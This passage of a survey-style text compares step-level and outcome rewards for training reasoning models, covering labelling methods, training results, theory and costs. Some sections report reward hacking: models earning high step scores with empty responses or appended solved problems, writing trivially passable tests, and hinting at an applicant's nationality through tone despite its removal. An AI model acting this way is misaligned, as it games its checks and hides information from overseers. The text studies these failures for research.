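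How the step scores are combined also matters. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct. Rollout scores instead each estimate the chance that the final answer will be correct, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. If a model has a 50% chance of reaching the correct answer from every step of a sound five-step solution, the product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked better for rollout-trained PRMs, while the product or the minimum worked better for the other two.

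The reversal is also small. The three PRMs differ by at most one percentage point on best-of-8, and about two-thirds of the gap between human labels and rollouts comes from one of the seven test sets, Minerva Math. The 16-point gap in finding errors is much stronger evidence about label quality. None of the three PRMs beat taking the most common answer among the eight, so the best-of-8 results gave little reason to use any of them.

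### Keeping only the labels on which two methods agree

Rollouts and judges tend to fail for different reasons. A rollout can succeed by repairing a mistake that a judge would notice. Judges, for their part, can accept a false claim from which no rollout succeeds. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods place the first error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on those samples found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

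They then applied the filter to 3 million samples and kept 1.5 million. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM reached an F1 of 73.5, compared with 56.5 for a model of the same size trained on human labels. A 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3. The smaller PRM also beat majority voting on best-of-8, 67.6% to 66.2%. Filtering probably removes many of the hardest solutions, since a judge and a completer are most likely to disagree on those, but at this scale the benefit of cleaner labels outweighed the loss of data.

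In the experiments, hard labels worked better than soft ones once the data had been filtered. It was best to call a step wrong only if all eight rollouts failed. Requiring two or more successes to call a step correct made the PRM worse.

Xie and colleagues use a judge more narrowly, to discard successful rollouts in which later text corrects the step being labeled. In Ana's case, the judge would discard the rollout containing "Wait", leaving step 3 with no successes and a label of 0. This filtering raised their PRM's average F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. The judge can't help when the completer fails to finish from a correct step, so they also used the PRM's predictions to replace labels that differed strongly from them, then trained it again. After several rounds, its average F1 reached 57.4.

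That is roughly the score from human labels, and Ding and colleagues reached 59.1 with corrected rollout labels and no judge. Their lead over human labels came from the easier problems, though. Their PRM scored 80.9 on grade-school problems, against 68.2 with human labels, but 45.9 against 50.7 on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench.

### Learning to grade steps from outcomes alone

Rollouts turn final checks into step labels before training begins. Another approach trains a model directly on outcomes, and the model has to infer which steps were responsible. Yang and colleagues describe one such method, PRIME, which derives step rewards from a model trained on outcome labels and keeps updating that model with new attempts. These implicit PRMs don't need step labels, but they have been poor at locating errors.

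Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine outcomes with a fifth of PRM800K's human-labelled data. Their PRM predicts two things about each step: the probability that it breaks a sound solution, and the probability that it repairs a broken one. If v is the probability that the solution is sound so far, then

new v = v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair

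Suppose v is 0.95 before the slip in Ana's solution, and the PRM gives step 3 a break probability of 0.9 and no chance of repair. Then v falls to 0.095. If the next line is "Wait, 20 − 12 is 8", with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.8, v climbs back to about 0.81. A product of step scores could never rise again after falling. The human labels set the value of v at particular steps, and the outcome label sets it at the end, so an error in the final prediction also adjusts the break and repair probabilities for earlier steps. When the researchers used PRMs to decide which partial solutions to continue, their PRM improved on Qwen's filtered PRM by an average of 5.6%.

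Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, train a grader without step labels. The grader is a language model that reasons in writing about a solution, marks every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict is right, regardless of how it marked the steps. A grader that finds the error in 20 − 12 = 6 is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training makes careful checking more likely.

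A reasoning model with 4 billion parameters improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on 3,200 solutions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which the researchers asked to judge the steps without further training, scored about 79, while o1-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, scored 87.9. The improvement depended on the written reasoning. In a test with a non-reasoning version of the 4-billion-parameter model, F1 rose by 13.9 points when the grader explained itself before giving labels, but by 0.7 when it gave only the labels. An implicit PRM built on that version scored 41.5 even with 197,000 solutions.

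Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the grader's reasoning must contain about the steps. In words, it is

information about the steps ≥ (uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning) − (a term for wrong verdicts) − (uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step's correctness is known)

In mathematics the last term is usually small, because knowing which steps are right nearly determines whether the answer is right. An agent, however, can fail because it didn't do something, such as run a search, even if every action it took was reasonable. The method accordingly helped less on agents' attempts, where the same model's accuracy in finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%.

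The limit applies to what the reasoning contains and doesn't guarantee that the step labels are right. One weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, kept getting better at verdicts while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned to predict failure without finding the cause. The reward also doesn't encourage the grader to object to the solution about Tyrion's masks, since the right verdict on its answer is "correct".

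### Graders trained without labels or answers

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, remove the answer check as well. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and take the probability a language model gives that sign. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 after Ana's first three steps. The score for a first error in step 3 is then 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.60, and for a first error in step 2 it is 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 0.10. They score several solutions together so that the model can use its marks on one as examples for the next. They train a PRM to pick the error positions that score highest.

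This PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench. The same language model scored about 37 when it judged solutions one at a time, so scoring them together helped a lot. But the training signal comes from the model's own judgments, so training won't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. On best-of-8, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1% and an otherwise identical one trained on human labels scored 60.0%. Gadetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that a useful PRM need not locate errors perfectly. It may equally be that best-of-8 barely distinguishes between PRMs, since all ten they tested, nine of them supervised, scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. *SPRM* (2026), which trains a PRM on Math-Shepherd's solutions without their step labels, tests error-finding, credit and best-of-N selection separately.

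Several automatic methods now find errors better than PRMs trained on PRM800K, but the size of the lead is hard to interpret. The best comparison is with Qwen's filtered labels, because both PRMs were built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, though the filtered set was several times larger. Fan and colleagues started from a newer model that already scored 60.3 without any training, higher than the PRM trained on human labels, and they did not train that model on human labels for comparison. All these F1 scores measure agreement with the people who marked ProcessBench. On university-level proofs, where Fang and colleagues' mathematicians often disagreed about the first wrong step, it would be harder to say which grader was right.

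## Does rewarding the steps train a better reasoner than rewarding the result?

A process reward model (PRM) that finds errors well may not be a good source of reward, because training changes what the model writes, while error-finding tests and best-of-N selection use solutions it has already written. The debate over which reward trains better reasoners began with two studies, from 2022 and 2023, that seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

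### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's word problems. For the most outcome-based version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it to imitate the ones with the right final answer. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best model. They trained the process-based version to imitate human-written worked solutions. The researchers counted these as process feedback because they show a model what good steps look like, although nobody had graded the model's own steps.

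For each test problem, each model wrote 96 solutions and gave its most common answer. The outcome-based model got 23.5% of the final answers wrong and the process-based model 22.3%. But trace error, the share of right answers with a wrong step in the working, was 19.8% for the outcome-based model and 11.4% for the process-based model. The annotators often disagreed about the working, but the outcome-based model had the higher trace error whether it took one objection or two to count a solution as flawed.

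The researchers also used reward models in training, which allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of label. An outcome reward model (ORM) picked the best of 96 complete solutions for the model to imitate, while the PRM picked the best candidate for each step. In each case, the same reward model also helped choose the answers in testing.

| Starting point | Further training | Final-answer error (%) | Trace error (%) |
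|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | Imitates solutions with right answers | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Human-written solutions | None | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Five examples in the prompt | Imitates solutions the ORM prefers | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Human-written solutions | Imitates solutions the ORM prefers | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Human-written solutions | Imitates steps the PRM prefers | 12.9 | 3.8 |

The last two rows are almost the same, so human step labels gave no visible advantage over labels for final answers. The ORM seems to have learned to judge steps even though it was trained only on outcome labels. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77% of the time.

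This can happen because steps recur across solutions. Every step of Ana's wrong solution would be labelled "incorrect", but the first two also begin many successful solutions. An ORM that has seen enough solutions will score those two steps highly, as a human grader would. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a sound step than to check the final answer by working it out. They warn that this may not apply in other fields, where bad reasoning can more often lead to highly rated results. Their PRM also learned from only 1,560 graded solutions and started as a copy of the ORM, which probably made the two more alike.

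A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for step labels. Their PRM chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the MATH test problems, beating both an ORM and majority voting. Its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the PRM chose correctly for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

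Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels train a reward model to select solutions better. They did not test whether step labels train a better reasoner, because they deliberately left out reinforcement learning and used one fixed model to write all the solutions. Their two large reward models had also learned from different solutions. For a fairer comparison, they trained much smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions labelled by the large PRM. Step labels worked best for every amount of data, even when the large PRM also supplied the outcome labels and could penalize right answers with bad reasoning.

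Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Uesato and colleagues' earlier study to the amount of data. In their experiments, a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which is roughly the comparison Uesato and colleagues had made. Larger numbers of step labels performed better than outcome labels, and PRM800K has step labels for 75,000 solutions. The harder problems may also have contributed. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning only that an attempt failed isn't very informative.

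### Why developers turned to outcome rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) showed how much a model could improve without step labels. The DeepSeek team started with a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They rewarded it only for passing the answer matching and unit tests described earlier and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, up from 15.6% at the start of this training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%.

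The reward didn't specify how to reason, but the model's traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its work, try other approaches and write "wait" before reconsidering a step. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages of training and scored 79.8%.

The team worried that models would exploit PRMs as well as outcome reward models. Retraining a reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. Training also produced far more attempts than human graders could cover. It ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts, or about 70 times the number of solutions in PRM800K.

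DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with outcome rewards, produced reasoning that was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek trained it on several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance.

These results show that a model can become a strong reasoner without step rewards, at least if it can already solve some of the problems at the start. The team attributes the result to a capable starting model, hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power. Step rewards might still have done as well or better, since the team did not publish a matching run with a good PRM.

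### How models exploit learned step rewards

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a simple test of whether a PRM is safe to train on. The researchers train a model on AIME problems with the PRM's scores as its reward, and track both the average PRM score and the share of right answers. If the PRM rewards good reasoning, the two should rise together.

A model can easily earn high step scores without reasoning well. In runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, models learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the process reward model (PRM) scored highly. This happened much later with their unsupervised PRM than with an otherwise identical one trained on human labels. In another run, the model gave real solutions but wrote each one as a single long step. Multiplying the step scores to get the reward favours solutions with fewer steps, so a model can gain by not dividing its work.

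*ScalePRM* (2025) reports a stranger exploit, in which the model attempted the given problem and then added a different problem that was already solved. The reward model gave the whole response full marks even though the attempt was wrong. With two PRMs as the source of reward, the model reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps. With an ORM, training went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed, so a shorter experiment would have missed the collapse.

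The fix was to require exactly one answer and forbid any text after it. With these rules, rewards from a PRM that wrote out its assessments produced a model that scored higher on every benchmark in the paper than one trained by checking answers against the correct ones. PRMs can therefore work as rewards, but this result comes from a 7-billion-parameter model and depended on finding the exploit first. The concern in *DeepSeek-R1* was about much longer training, which gives a model more time to find other exploits.

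A developer can also keep the answer check and add a smaller reward for steps. *VeriGate* treats how to combine the two as the main design problem, because a badly combined reward could lose the reliability of the answer check.

### Is a final result much harder to learn from?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, outcome training does not need far more attempts than step-level training. A large difference would be expected if outcome feedback left out essential information.

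If the reward for an attempt is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps, the totals for whole attempts can show how the steps compare. Suppose one attempt takes step A and then C and earns 2 points, another takes A and then D and earns 1, and a third takes B and then C and earns 1. The first two show that C is worth one point more than D, and the first and third show that A is worth one point more than B. Taking B and then D should therefore earn 0, although nobody has tried that combination or scored any individual step.

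Their method does this for a large set of attempts by finding the step rewards that best fit the totals. A developer can then train on the fitted rewards as if they were real step labels. With high probability, the error in predicting how well a model will do is at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts in the data, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a given action in a given situation and how often the model that produced the data did. If H grows tenfold and C stays the same, the formula requires 1,000 times as many attempts to guarantee the same accuracy. This growth is large but polynomial, whereas exponential growth would soon make learning impossible.

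The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. In a maze, many routes pass through the same junction, so data from one route helps in judging another. A language model's situation is everything it has written so far, so two attempts that differ in one early word never share a situation after that. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 particular choices, it is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely to produce the whole sequence, and C can be that large. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models writing token by token, coverage of single actions amounts to coverage of whole attempts. Learning from step labels requires coverage too, so the comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful for either.

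They also proved a result about step rewards estimated from rollouts. The change in the chance of success at each step, which is the credit defined earlier, can safely serve as a reward, while the chance itself can lead training to the wrong behaviour. In Ana's wrong solution, the shares of successful rollouts after the five steps were 1, 0.875, 0.125, 0 and 0. These add up to 2, whereas a correct solution written in one line would get only 1. Credits don't have this problem because the intermediate values cancel when they are added:

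(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (v_H − v_(H−1)) = v_H − v₀

where v₀ is the chance of success before the first step and v_H is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If v₀ is 0.9, the wrong solution gets −0.9 in total and the correct one gets 0.1.

Later work found limits to the equivalence. Jia and colleagues had studied learning from a fixed set of attempts. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied a learner that collects new attempts as it goes. They found a method that works with outcome rewards under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed a two-step problem where outcome rewards require exponentially more attempts than step rewards as the number of quantities that determine the reward grows.

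Early steps are also harder to judge from the final result when the chain of steps is long. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, modelled a chain in which each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier one. If each step leaves a fraction η of this signal, η^k is left after k steps. When η is 0.9, about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage factory process, 10,000 final inspections are enough to judge only the last 47 stages when η is 0.85, but all 50 when η is 0.90.

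Extra attempts from the same starting point help less than independent ones would, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, even unlimited attempts provide no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi concludes that very long tasks need intermediate checks, and that evenly spaced checks are best when every step degrades the signal equally.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from a single reward per trace even though its traces were long, possibly because it could already write mostly sound steps and didn't have to learn the value of each one from scratch. It also learned to go back and correct mistakes, which makes an early error matter less. Emadi's result is more worrying for long agent tasks, where an early action may be impossible to undo.

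### Comparisons from 2026

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) more directly compared training with rewards for each step and training with rewards for the whole attempt. Its models searched for evidence and then answered medical questions. A model judge graded their work against a rubric of 15 yes-or-no criteria based on medical practice, such as whether the model had assessed the evidence it found. The researchers rewarded some models only for right answers. The others also earned a rubric reward, either for the whole attempt or for each step. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of medical questions. The warm-up was training on sample solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

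| Reward | 1.7B model | 4B model | 1.7B model after warm-up | 4B model after warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Right answer and rubric, whole attempt | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Right answer and rubric, each step | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

The rubric helped little when the judge used it to give a single score, but it helped in all four cases when the judge applied it to each step. This suggests that the benefit came from placing the feedback at the right step and not only from the extra information in the rubric. The step-level method also compared each step with others in similar situations, which may account for some of the gain. For the 4-billion-parameter model without warm-up, more than half of the gain over answer-only training came from one test set, on medical calculations. The advantage was much smaller after the warm-up,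 so step rewards may matter less for a model that has already learned good habits from a stronger one.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a larger gain from rewarding steps on GSM8K with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. Training on this reward alone raised accuracy from 33.1% to 63.7%, while training on final answers alone raised it to 53.8%. Training on a mix of 90% final-answer reward and 10% step reward raised it to only 49.3%, less than either reward alone.

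The step reward used the reference working as well as the answer, so it supplied more information as well as finer feedback. The paper's results contradict its abstract, which says that process rewards improved the validity of the steps. On 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's traces were valid, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model and 56% before training. The process-trained model wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves, probably because its reward checked the numbers but not the connections between them. A mixture of 90% process and 10% outcome reward did better, with 60% valid traces and 61.1% accuracy, although differences on 45 questions are uncertain.

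A small step reward can also prevent outcome training from weakening a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the weight of a reward for matching a reference trace in logic problems. When trained with only the outcome reward, the model got worse at abduction (working back from observations to an explanation). Giving the trace reward a weight of 0.2 was enough to reverse the decline.

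All these experiments used small models, and each had some way to judge steps on its task. They are reasonable evidence that step rewards help when a model is weak and the judgements are good, but they don't show that the same gains would appear in a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

Trace error shows whether the working is sound, but a model may write sound working and not use it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by stopping traces at successive points, making the model answer immediately, and comparing the probability of its final answer at each point with the probability after the full trace. If the two are almost the same from the first few words, the answer was effectively settled before the reasoning began.

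They also removed the answer from each trace and gave the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without it. If the second model gave the same answer both times, they counted the reasoning as sufficient.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of the puzzles the answer came to depend less on the reasoning, and on 17 the reasoning became less sufficient. They then trained the model to answer without reasoning. This worked about as well as training with reasoning on the puzzles where both measures ended up low. Where at least one ended up high, training with reasoning gave accuracy 18 percentage points higher. The model therefore seems to have neglected reasoning mainly where it didn't need it. In the chess experiment described earlier, outcome-only training also made a model more likely to choose a move other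 than the one its own analysis rated highest.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies that don't require grading individual steps. For eight puzzles with very low scores, they first trained the model on 512 traces from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, about 75% of its traces had sufficient reasoning, compared with under 10% without the initial training, and accuracy was also higher. The other remedy added a reward for one of the two measures to the outcome reward, which improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. Developers who want reasoning that people can follow may therefore be able to reward that quality directly, without labeling every step.

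### The safety argument for judging steps

Some researchers favour step-level feedback even if it doesn't produce better answers. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction over many conversations. It could earn more reward by gradually steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, and training gave the action no credit for later ratings, the assistant would gain nothing from changing users' preferences.

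The second condition is essential because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for all the steps, so an early action can earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by training each action only on its own reward. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later, so the model can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

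They tested the method on a two-turn programming task. In the first turn, the model wrote tests for a problem described in English, and a model judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they were thorough. In the second turn, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed those tests. If the task is to recognise leap years, for example, tests for 2001, 2002 and 2003 can all be correct, but a program that always answers "no" would pass them.

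Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 1 point in the first turn, but the program that follows earns 1 point with easy tests and 0.6 with thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours easy tests because they lead to a total of 2 points, compared with 1.6 for thorough tests. MONA compares only the first-turn rewards, which are equal, so it does not favour easy tests.

In ten runs of each method, the model with ordinary training learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both models received the same rewards for the same steps, so step-level rewards alone did not prevent the hacking. The hacking depended on whether an action could earn credit for later rewards. The experiment doesn't show how often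 this problem arises in ordinary training, because the researchers set up the task to make the hacking likely and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

The source of the step rewards matters too. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on them using only the rewritten text. The researchers generated data in which nationality predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, such as by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this when a model judge scored the rewrites. The hints returned when the researchers instead scored each rewrite by letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task and checking the result. PRMs trained on rollouts get their labels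 in much the same way, so they would not provide this protection.

MONA can't stop a hack that takes only one step, such as a program that stores the expected output of every test. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake. They don't recommend MONA for current systems but see it as preparation for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

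Rewarding the steps a model writes down can also teach it to write what graders like without changing how it reaches its answers, and models increasingly solve problems without visible steps. Some researchers would therefore rather leave the steps out of the reward, so that the written reasoning remains better evidence of what the model is doing.

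## What does each kind of feedback cost?

When people grade solutions, the thousandth costs about as much as the first, because someone has to read it. A programmatic check is expensive to build but cheap to run again. For n attempts at a task, the two costs are roughly

human grading = n × s × p
programmatic check = B + n × c

Here s is the number of steps in an attempt, p is the price of one human judgement of a step, B is the price of building the check, and c is the price of running it once. Sampling the attempts costs the same either way, so neither formula includes it. The check becomes the cheaper option once n exceeds

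B / (s × p − c)

### Graders' pay

Annotators for *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for process reward models, spent about 10 minutes on each entry and earned $2 for it, or $12 an hour. This price is near the bottom of the range.

Experts cost much more. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gave a median advertised rate of $90 an hour on 4 December 2026 for mathematics and science work open to US residents. For this work, the platform Invisible advertised a median of $37 and AfterQuery a median of $114. For judging code, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a typical range of $35 to $140 and a median of $60. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports hourly rates of up to $120 for software engineers, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and $400 for civil rights attorneys. Developers who hire through a platform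 also pay its margin.

A reliable human verdict can take far longer than a single reading. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 human hours on the 1,019 recordings of computer-using agents in their OSReward benchmark, or about 47 minutes per recording. That time covers three independent graders, the senior reviewers and a second check of the hard cases. At $60 an hour, the work would cost $48,000, though graduate students may well charge less.

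Human grading also has some set-up costs. *StoryAlign* (2026) puts the cost of having English students judge stories at about $10,000, including developing and maintaining the annotation platform.

Developers also pay for labels they can't use. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After they excluded quality-control labels and steps that the labeller could not complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. They collected about 1.36 labels for each one they kept. Uesato and colleagues kept 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Including double grading and dropped data, each usable solution took about 1.5 gradings.

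### The price of a task with a check

Developers buy many of their tasks from specialist companies. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered prices from 18 people at such companies and at AI developers. A single task, consisting of an instruction and a grader, usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A purchase with exclusive rights costs four to five times as much as one without.

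An agent also needs an environment to act in, such as a copy of a website. SemiAnalysis reports that these copies often cost about $20,000 each as a one-time purchase, and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product like Slack. Since one environment can support hundreds of tasks, the cost per task may still be moderate. A $300,000 environment used for 300 tasks costs $1,000 per task.

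Models can build environments for much less. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 for one automated system. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that cheap tasks are a false economy because of what it costs to train on them. They assume 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480 per training run

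If a developer uses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400 in total, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task makes little sense if a bad task would waste that computing. This estimate comes from a company that sells environments and so has an interest in the conclusion. The company also says that DeepSeek-R1's training used 64 attempts per question, but *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number as 16. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $600. That is still 150 times the price of a $4 environment, so the argument still holds, but it supports spending hundreds of dollars on a task more clearly than thousands.

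Checking answers by program takes little work in mathematics, because one answer-matching program can serve every problem and each new problem needs only a reference answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that a final answer provides 1 to 4 tokens of supervision per question, whereas a worked solution takes hundreds. The two led to similar rates of wrong answers, so feedback on results can take little work even when a person supplies it. However, the number of tokens measures how much the person writes, not how much work it takes. If nobody has published the answer to a hard problem, someone has to solve it first.

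### A break-even point

Suppose a developer could either buy a coding task with tests or pay people to grade the attempts. A grader who earns $60 an hour and takes 10 minutes per attempt, as LSR-Ben's annotators did, costs $10 per attempt. If an attempt has ten steps, that is $1 a step.

For the cost of running the tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides a rough upper limit for short problems. Its training used about $202,000 of computing at $2 per processor-hour and covered about 5.3 million attempts, or about 4 cents each. This includes writing the attempts and updating the model, so the checks themselves must have cost less. For a $2,000 task, the break-even point is

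$2,000 / ($10 − $0.04) ≈ 201 attempts

The table repeats the calculation for other prices. The $47 price is for a grader who earns $60 an hour and spends as long on each attempt as Sun and colleagues' team did.

| Human price per attempt | $200 task | $2,000 task | $20,000 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 (10 minutes at $12 an hour) | 102 attempts | 1,020 attempts | 10,204 attempts |
| $10 (10 minutes at $60 an hour) | 20 attempts | 201 attempts | 2,008 attempts |
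| $47 (47 minutes at $60 an hour) | 4 attempts | 43 attempts | 426 attempts |

DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times, making 16 attempts each time, for an average of about 26 attempts per question. With the $10 grader, a $200 task would pay for itself within one such run, while a $2,000 task would need about eight runs. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts in each of five runs, or 320 in total, which is enough for the $2,000 task to pay for itself but far too few for the $20,000 one.

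These figures probably overstate the cost of the check, because the price of a task includes the instruction and often the software around it, which human graders would also need. But the grader's $10 pays for a verdict on every step, while the tests check only the finished program.

### Why people cannot grade every attempt

DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during training, about 70 times the number of solutions in PRM800K. Having people grade them at 10 minutes each would take about 887,000 hours, or more than 440 years of full-time work. The grading would cost $10.6 million at LSR-Ben's rate and about $80 million at the median hourly rate of $90 for mathematics and science. The computing for the training run cost $202,000. Ten minutes per attempt is probably too little, since the model's traces grew to thousands of tokens.

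Hiring more graders would not remove the delay. The model generated 8,192 attempts at a time, and the whole run took about 198 hours, so each round of generation and training lasted about 18 minutes on average. Training on a batch can't begin until the batch has its rewards. Even with 8,192 people each grading one attempt at the same time, grading would add 10 minutes to each round.

A reward model turns human labels into a fixed cost. At $2 per solution, labelling all 101,599 solutions collected for PRM800K would cost about $203,000, almost exactly the price of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's computing. Spread over 5.3 million attempts, that is about 4 cents per attempt, or 29 cents at the $90 rate. The developer must also pay to train and run the reward model, and the labels have to remain useful for the whole run.

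In *HaPRL* (2026), Chen, Niu and colleagues used human work in a similar way without training a separate reward model. They recorded how people moved their mouse and zoomed while searching large images for the answers to 1,104 questions. A model judge then compared each of the agent's searches with the person's search of the same image. Attempts with a wrong answer earned nothing, and correct ones earned more if the search was good. With eight attempts per question and three passes through the data, each recording helped grade up to 24 attempts.

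A small agent trained with recordings for 200 questions averaged 36.6% on six tests, compared with 34.0% after outcome-only training on all 1,104 questions. A few human recordings can therefore improve accuracy more than many extra answer checks. But the original model had scored 40.1% by answering directly without zooming, so 200 recordings were not enough to recover the accuracy lost in teaching it to search. With all 1,104 recordings, the agent reached 44.3%, compared with 36.4% when it was trained with the judge's scores but no recordings.

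### The running cost of automatic graders

A model judge is much cheaper than a person but can still cost more than the rest of training. Sun and colleagues estimate that judging their whole benchmark once costs about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or roughly 10 and 4 cents per recording. At those prices, judging 5.3 million recordings would cost about $520,000 or $235,000. The reward models they trained cost 30 to 60 times less to use than the strongest judges. On the hard subset, the larger reward model averaged 64.3% across successful and failed runs, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

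The tools a judge model uses can cost more than running the model itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026) estimates the cost of rewards for 300 training steps with 32,768 samples each. If Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every sample with one web search, the search fees alone would be $344,064. The paper's own method, which draws its rewards from a model's internal features, used about $3,818 of computing.

Smaller judges can run alongside training without slowing it much. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter model to label agents' attempts at simulated household tasks. One H100, a data-centre graphics processor, handled 61 to 109 long requests a minute. At $2 an hour for the H100, each request would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Generating the attempts took about 75% of the time in each training step, so labelling was not the bottleneck.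 In one set of runs that labelled only failed attempts, requests per step fell from about 116 to 14 as the agent improved.

Labels from rollouts don't require human graders, but they can take a lot of computing. At up to 4 cents each, the 80 continuations for a ten-step solution could cost about $3, more than LSR-Ben paid a person to annotate an entry. Using a smaller model or searching only for the first error would reduce the cost considerably.

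### Repairs and replacements

The formulas do not account for labels and checks going out of date. Rollout labels can go out of date as soon as the model changes because, as Xie and colleagues note, they depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. A correct step that gets a low label today might get a high one from a later model. A human label for correctness lasts longer, but a reward model trained on one model's mistakes may not recognise the next model's mistakes.

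Retraining the reward model is a recurring cost in reinforcement learning, and it is one reason the DeepSeek team avoided reward models on reasoning tasks.

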